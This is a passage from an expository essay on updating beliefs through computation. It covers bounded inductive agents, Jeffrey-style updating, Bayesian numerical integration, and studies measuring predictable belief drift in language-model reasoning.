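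Decisions raise a further problem. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, discusses programs that act only if they find a proof of some statement within a fixed budget, and presents logical induction as one way to replace this yes-or-no test with a graded credence. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, explain that maximising expected utility with those credences fails because it depends on claims about what would happen if the agent chose differently. If the agent's choice is the output of a known program, "The agent takes the second option" may be refutable, and a logical inductor's credences given a refutable sentence need not make sense. Choosing at random would keep every option possible, but Oesterheld and colleagues do not think rationality should require it.

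They define a different kind of agent, which has no credences in sentences. It faces an endless series of decisions, each with finitely many options, and sees only the reward of the option it takes, a number from 0 to 1. Before each choice it estimates this reward. A list of hypotheses competes to advise it, each recommending an option and promising a reward. A boundedly rational inductive agent meets two conditions:

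- In the long run, its average estimate is no higher than its average reward.
- If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate infinitely often, the agent must have tested it by taking the options it recommended. The rewards in those tests must fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

A program can meet both conditions by holding an auction among hypotheses in each round. The highest bidder chooses the option, pays its bid and collects the reward. No hypothesis can bid more than its wealth, but each receives a small allowance so that it can try again. The agent needs slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it considers.

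Oesterheld and colleagues illustrate the conditions with binary digits of pi. In round t the agent can take either a known reward x, which varies from round to round, or a reward equal to the digit at position 2ᵗ. One hypothesis always takes x and promises x. It always keeps its promise, so from some round on the agent's estimate must be at least x. Another hypothesis always takes the digit and promises 0.49. If the agent cannot predict the digits, the tests yield 0.5 on average, so from some round on the agent's estimate must also be at least 0.49. The same applies to promises of 0.499, 0.4999 and so on. The estimate must therefore approach or exceed the larger of x and 1/2, and the agent has to earn that much on average. It can do so only by taking x in nearly all rounds where x exceeds 1/2 and the digit in nearly all rounds where x is lower.

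An agent of this kind can also learn when a computation is worth running. Suppose that in each round it can either guess a decimal digit of pi, for an average reward of 0.1, or run a program first and then name the digit, for a guaranteed reward of 0.8 (1 for the correct digit, less 0.2 for running the program). Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if an efficient program can identify an option with a guaranteed reward of at least 0.8 in every round, the agent's average reward is at least 0.8 in the long run. The agent must therefore run the program in nearly every round. It never has to estimate the value of information or the effort of thinking about it.

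The example works only because computing and betting are a single option. These agents aim only for the current round's reward, so they have no reason to run a computation whose result would be useful only in the next round. The guarantee also concerns long-run averages, so the agent may choose badly in any finite number of rounds. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether a similar theory could also provide the coherence of logical induction.

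### Updating without conditionalisation

Pettigrew's, Garber's and Gaifman's reasoners update by conditionalising on worlds or sentences, but a logical inductor does not. When a theorem B joins the list, the price of A moves to a value that no trader can exploit, and this new price need not equal the old price of A given B.

In a talk, Demski drew a general lesson about rational belief from this feature of logical induction and connected it with Richard Jeffrey's radical probabilism. As Demski explains in *Radical Probabilism*, this version of Bayesianism rejects the strong link between conditional probability and updating.

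According to *Radical probabilism and Bayesian conditioning*, conditionalising is appropriate only when experience makes a person certain of some statement E and leaves their credences given E unchanged. Philosophers call the second condition rigidity, and Jeffrey denied that it always holds. Computation provides good examples of it failing. Suppose a reasoner has a credence of 0.3 in s given L, and a program takes a week to establish L. During that week the reasoner may discover connections between the two statements that raise this conditional credence to 0.5. Moving to a credence of 0.3 in s when the program finishes would then ignore those discoveries.

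A computation may also shift credences without making anything certain. Suppose a half-finished calculation raises a reasoner's credence that a digit is even from 0.5 to 0.9. Under Jeffrey's rule, the new credence in any other statement A is

0.9 × c(A given even) + 0.1 × c(A given odd).

Demski prefers an equivalent method, virtual evidence, which specifies how strongly the experience favors one answer, not what the final credence should be. Here the odds on "even" rise from 1:1 to 9:1, so the evidence has a strength of 9. If a second, independent clue has a strength of 2, the odds become 18:1 whichever clue comes first. If the reasoner is instead told to move to 0.9 and to move to 2/3, the order matters because the later instruction overrides the earlier one.

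A defender of conditionalisation can cite Huttegger's theorem to reply that such changes may still count as conditionalising in some richer set of possibilities. But a reasoner who does not have those possibilities in mind cannot use them to decide how to update.

The dispute matters less for the value of free computation than it may seem, because the proof of Good's theorem from reflection does not assume conditionalisation. A logical inductor comes to satisfy an approximate form of reflection without conditionalising. Planning does become less convenient. Savage's bettor could work out a program's value by listing its possible outputs and conditionalising on each, but a reasoner who does not conditionalise must estimate what their credences will be after each output, and on any given day those estimates may be badly wrong.

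## Two applied cases: numerical integration and language-model reasoning

A person who needs the integral of a function often has a formula for the function but none for the integral. A computer can evaluate the function at any point in nanoseconds, but the integral depends on the function's values at infinitely many points. Standard methods use a few points and return a single estimate. In probabilistic numerics, the person starts with credences about the whole function, treats each computed value as data, and ends with credences about the integral.

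*Probabilistic Integration* (2015) traces the philosophy behind this approach to work by Larkin, Kadane, Diaconis and O'Hagan between 1972 and 1992. Hennig, Osborne and Girolami (2015), in *Probabilistic Numerics and Uncertainty in Computations*, suggest that Diaconis's 1988 paper was the first to clearly connect a prior over functions with a standard integration rule. Sullivan (2018) credits Sul′din with a result of this kind in 1959. Cockayne, Oates and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian Probabilistic Numerical Methods*, set out general conditions for such a method to count as Bayesian. As Sullivan states the definition, the method's output must equal the prior conditionalised on the computed values.

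### A Brownian-motion prior

Brownian motion is a random path that starts at 0. Its change over any interval is normally distributed, with a variance equal to the interval's length, and its changes over non-overlapping intervals are independent. Suppose a reasoner wants to know F, the integral of a function f from 0 to 1, and its credences about f are those given by Brownian motion.

1. The covariance of f(s) and f(t) is the smaller of s and t.
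2. F has mean 0. Its variance is the average of that covariance over all pairs s and t, which is 1/3.
3. The covariance of F and f(1) is the average of t from 0 to 1, which is 1/2. The variance of f(1) is 1.
4. After computing f(1), the reasoner's mean for F is therefore f(1)/2, and the variance is 1/3 − (1/2)² = 1/12.

The new mean is the area under a straight line from 0 to f(1). This is the trapezoidal rule's estimate, found by joining the computed points with straight lines and taking the area below them.

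Before the evaluation, f(1) has mean 0, so the expected new mean of F is also 0 and the estimate satisfies the martingale property. Reflection holds too, because the possible values of f(1) form a partition and the reasoner conditionalises on the true one. Suppose a free contract pays F dollars, with the holder paying if F is negative. Accepting it now has an expected gain of zero. If the reasoner computes f(1) first and accepts only if it is positive, the expected gain, calculated before the evaluation, is about 20 cents.

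These credences don't take the formula for f into account, much as the statistician's credences about θ didn't take into account that θ equals 2/π. Hennig and colleagues point out that a computer has the function's source code and can use it to check some prior assumptions, such as how many times the function is differentiable. A prior can therefore include whatever can be learned from the formula with little computation and still leave the integral uncertain.

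### Choosing the next point

Suppose the reasoner has computed f(1), and will compute f(1/2) next if f(1) is positive and f(1/4) if it is negative. This does no harm, because once the reasoner knows f(1), the rule determines the next point, and the possible values there form a partition. If the next point is 1/2, for example, the new estimate will be f(1/2)/2 + f(1)/4. The reasoner currently expects f(1/2) to be f(1)/2, so it expects the new estimate to equal the present one, f(1)/2. The choice of point carries no further information because it depends only on what the reasoner already knows.

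This would change if the choice depended on values the reasoner had not seen. Suppose a program computes both f(1/2) and f(1) and prints only the larger, with its position. A reasoner who conditions only on f having the printed value at that position will estimate F as 3/4 of the value if the position is 1/2, and as half of it if the position is 1. Under the original credences, this estimate averages about 0.14 instead of 0. The average returns to 0 if the reasoner also conditions on the program having printed that value because it was the larger.

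With a Brownian-motion prior, the remaining variance depends on where the reasoner evaluates the function, not on the values it finds, so it can choose all the points in advance to minimise that variance. The best single point is 2/3, which leaves a variance of 1/27, less than half of what remains after evaluating f(1). With other priors, earlier values can help the reasoner choose later points. Hennig and colleagues describe a method for positive functions that chooses each point to reduce uncertainty about the integral. On a 19-dimensional integral from a simulated search for planets, it reached a given precision much faster than Monte Carlo methods.

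### Refitting the prior

The trapezoidal rule corresponds to many priors. Multiplying every variance in the Brownian-motion prior by a number c leaves the estimate at f(1)/2 but changes the remaining variance to c/12. Someone unsure how large c should be may be tempted to choose the value that best fits the computed data.

After one evaluation, the best-fitting c is f(1)². The standard deviation of F is then |f(1)|/√12, so the estimate is √3 standard deviations from zero whatever the value of f(1). The reasoner therefore has credence 0.96 that F has the same sign as f(1). Under the original prior, with c = 1, the credence that they have the same sign is only 5/6.

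Checking the martingale property would not detect the problem. The credence that F is positive starts at 1/2 and moves to 0.96 or 0.04 with equal probability, so its expected value is still 1/2. But reflection fails, because the present credence that F is positive, given that the later credence will be 0.96, is 5/6. Suppose one ticket pays $1 if F is positive, another pays $1 if F is negative, and each costs 90 cents. The reasoner would decline both now, but after refitting will buy one of them. By the original credences, that purchase has an expected loss of about 7 cents, so the free evaluation has negative value.

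A reasoner who is unsure about c can instead assign credences to its possible values at the start. After computing f(1), the reasoner updates the credences about c and F together by ordinary conditionalisation, and reflection holds. Hennig and colleagues discuss this kind of inference over several possible priors, which takes more computation than fixing one prior.

Refitting makes sense because the original prior may be bad. Hennig and colleagues tried two priors on two functions. One prior, which assumed great smoothness, worked well on a smooth function, and its error estimates shrank roughly in step with the real errors. On a rough function, its error estimates were much too small. Good's theorem applies to both priors but guarantees nothing about the real error, so a person may reasonably give up reflection relative to a prior they distrust.

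Recent work applies these ideas to Gaussian processes, a family of priors that includes Brownian motion. The computation needed for exact updating grows steeply with the size of the dataset, so people use approximations and often ignore the resulting error. In *Posterior and Computational Uncertainty in Gaussian Processes*, Wenger, Pleiss and colleagues (2022) developed methods whose variance includes uncertainty from both limited data and limited computation. They prove that this variance is a tight worst-case bound on the squared error of the estimate. *Computation-Aware Gaussian Processes* (2024) extends the approach to large datasets and fits the prior's parameters to the data. It reports less overconfidence than some common approximations. However, because the prior changes with the data, the simple argument for reflection no longer applies.

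### Measuring drift in language models

Language models can also change their answers by computing. In chain-of-thought reasoning, a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, often without receiving any new data. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, tested whether the resulting changes of belief are predictable. They fitted the equation

change in belief = β₁ × earlier belief + β₀ + error

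and called the slope β₁ the Martingale Score. A positive slope means that high beliefs tend to rise relative to low ones, which they call entrenchment. For example, if the slope is 0.1 and beliefs of 0.5 stay put on average, beliefs of 0.9 rise to 0.94 and beliefs of 0.1 fall to 0.06.

The experiments covered GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash, and Llama 4 Scout and Maverick, all now well behind the best models. Each model was run with three prompts: one with no special instruction, one telling it to think critically, and one telling it to argue only for its existing belief. Every combination of model, prompt, domain and reasoning method covered more than 100 questions. The table gives the slopes per step of chain-of-thought reasoning, with 18 combinations of model and prompt in each domain.

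| Domain | Questions | Range of slopes | Mean slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | Future events, from Metaculus and Polymarket | 0.002 to 0.090 | 0.037 |
| Value-laden questions | Posts on the Reddit forum ChangeMyView | 0.050 to 0.146 | 0.103 |
| Paper review | Acceptance of papers at a machine-learning conference | −0.149 to 0.103 | 0.057 |

Of the 54 slopes, 51 were positive, and 48 of those differed significantly from zero. The three negative ones all came from paper review under the instruction to argue for the existing belief. He et al. report a mean of 0.086 for paper review, which matches the average of the slopes' absolute values. When two copies of a model debated each other, none of the forecasting slopes differed significantly from zero.

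This study measured beliefs by having GPT-4o read each chain of reasoning and estimate, as an independent observer, how likely the statement was after each step. Its estimates correlated at 0.72 and 0.88 with those of two human evaluators. But because GPT-4o was prompted for its own assessment, a slope may partly reflect how it responds to one-sided arguments. Asking the reasoning model directly for its probability may work better. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, inferred a model's belief from its answers to many differently worded questions and decisions. For the most capable models, a single stated probability predicted the other answers over 90% as well as the inferred belief did.

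Correct reasoning can also produce a positive slope. Suppose a model assigns a belief of 0.8 to each of 100 statements, of which 90 are true, and 0.2 to each of another 100, of which 10 are true. It then reasons to the right answer every time, ending with a belief of 1 in every true statement and 0 in every false one. The average belief rises from 0.8 to 0.9 in the first group and falls from 0.2 to 0.1 in the second, for a slope of 1/3. The slope is positive because the model was underconfident at the start. The score compares beliefs with averages over a set of questions, while the martingale property compares them with the reasoner's own expectations. Those averages and expectations can differ when the reasoner's credences do not match the actual frequencies.

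He and colleagues found that in forecasting, combinations with slopes further from zero tended to be less accurate. They measured accuracy by the Brier score, the average squared distance between belief and outcome, on which always answering 0.5 scores 0.25. On the fitted line for chain-of-thought forecasting, a slope of 0 corresponded to a score slightly better than 0.25, and a slope of 0.04 to one worse than 0.25. They did not demonstrate the link for paper review, and suggest that acceptance decisions are too noisy a standard. They also observed a small tendency for beliefs to move towards the truth, so predictable drift does not imply that the reasoning was worthless.

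### Measurements from 2026

Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, found drift in the opposite direction. They applied the same regression to five newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, as the models chose chemical and biological experiments and saw the results. The slopes were negative at every step, whether or not the prompt gave the substances' real names. The models overreacted to new data, most strongly after the first batch.

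They also corrected an error in the original method. When a judge measures beliefs imprecisely, a reading that is too high by chance usually precedes a lower one, which produces a negative slope even if the underlying beliefs do not drift. For this reason, a simulated reasoner that updated perfectly scored −0.035. The corrected score uses the reading before the earlier belief to separate real differences in belief from measurement errors, and it was close to zero for the simulated reasoner. The models' slopes remained negative after the correction. Independent measurement errors push slopes down, so they cannot explain the positive slopes that He and colleagues found.

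The two studies are compatible because one measures reasoning without new data and the other measures responses to experiments. The study without new data is more relevant to the value of free computation. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) proposes a mechanism that could produce entrenchment in such reasoning. A model settles on a hypothesis at the start, and each later step depends on the text so far, so steps that contradict the hypothesis become unlikely.

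Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, studied a simpler process with no outside data. Two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B, answered the same multiple-choice question repeatedly with their own previous answers in context. In their main example, the probabilities of the answers drifted over roughly the first five repetitions and then settled. Training the models to match their own later probabilities greatly reduced the drift.

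Reducing drift did not always improve calibration. For Llama, with five sample answers in the prompt, training reduced the calibration error, the typical gap between confidence and accuracy, from 0.197 to 0.067 on one benchmark but increased it from 0.128 to 0.157 on another. Kim and colleagues conclude that the martingale property is necessary but not sufficient for valid Bayesian inference.

Other tests measure conditional beliefs directly. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) checks stated beliefs against the law of iterated expectation, which requires a belief to equal the average of the beliefs conditional on each possible answer, weighted by the probability of each answer. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) reports that models that answer without reasoning update inaccurately, even in a simple setting with an exact solution.

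### What a slope of zero would not show

A slope of zero does not rule out drift. If reasoning raises every belief by 0.1, the change is perfectly predictable, but it appears only in β₀ and the slope is zero. Beliefs may also rise on one topic and fall on another, so that the changes cancel. To look for this, experimenters could sample several chains of reasoning for each question and average the final beliefs. A single chain is a poor guide because the result can depend heavily on which chain is sampled. When Smolin and Wilder sampled several chains about the same case from two models, the choice of chain accounted for about half of the variation in the stated probabilities.

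Even if no drift is hidden, the reasoning may still do harm, as the earlier faulty procedure showed. The table describes a model that starts with well-calibrated beliefs about 200 statements and always moves them in the wrong direction.

| Starting belief | Statements | Later belief if true | Later belief if false | Average later belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 40 true, 60 false | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
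| 0.6 | 60 true, 40 false | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.6 |

Both β₀ and β₁ are exactly zero, yet the Brier score worsens from 0.24 to 0.54. Reflection fails for anyone who knows these figures, since every statement with a later belief of 0.9 is false. Akke and colleagues also compared how far beliefs move with how much their uncertainty falls. They measured the uncertainty of a belief b by b(1 − b). For a reasoner with the martingale property, the average squared change in belief must equal the average fall in uncertainty. The model in the table passes this test too, because the equality holds whenever later beliefs average to the earlier belief.

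He and colleagues suggest using the score as a training objective. A model whose beliefs never changed would get a perfect score, so training would also have to reward accuracy.

A direct test of reflection would ask a model, before it reasons, how likely a statement is, assuming the model will later give it a belief of 0.9. A check against the facts would count how many of the statements later given a belief of 0.9 are true. *Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales* (2026) develops a statistical test for repeated forecasts of a single outcome, based on a proof that calibration is equivalent to the martingale property for a certain sequence of whole probability distributions. Counting true statements requires knowing the answers, but He and colleagues designed their score for questions whose answers nobody knows.
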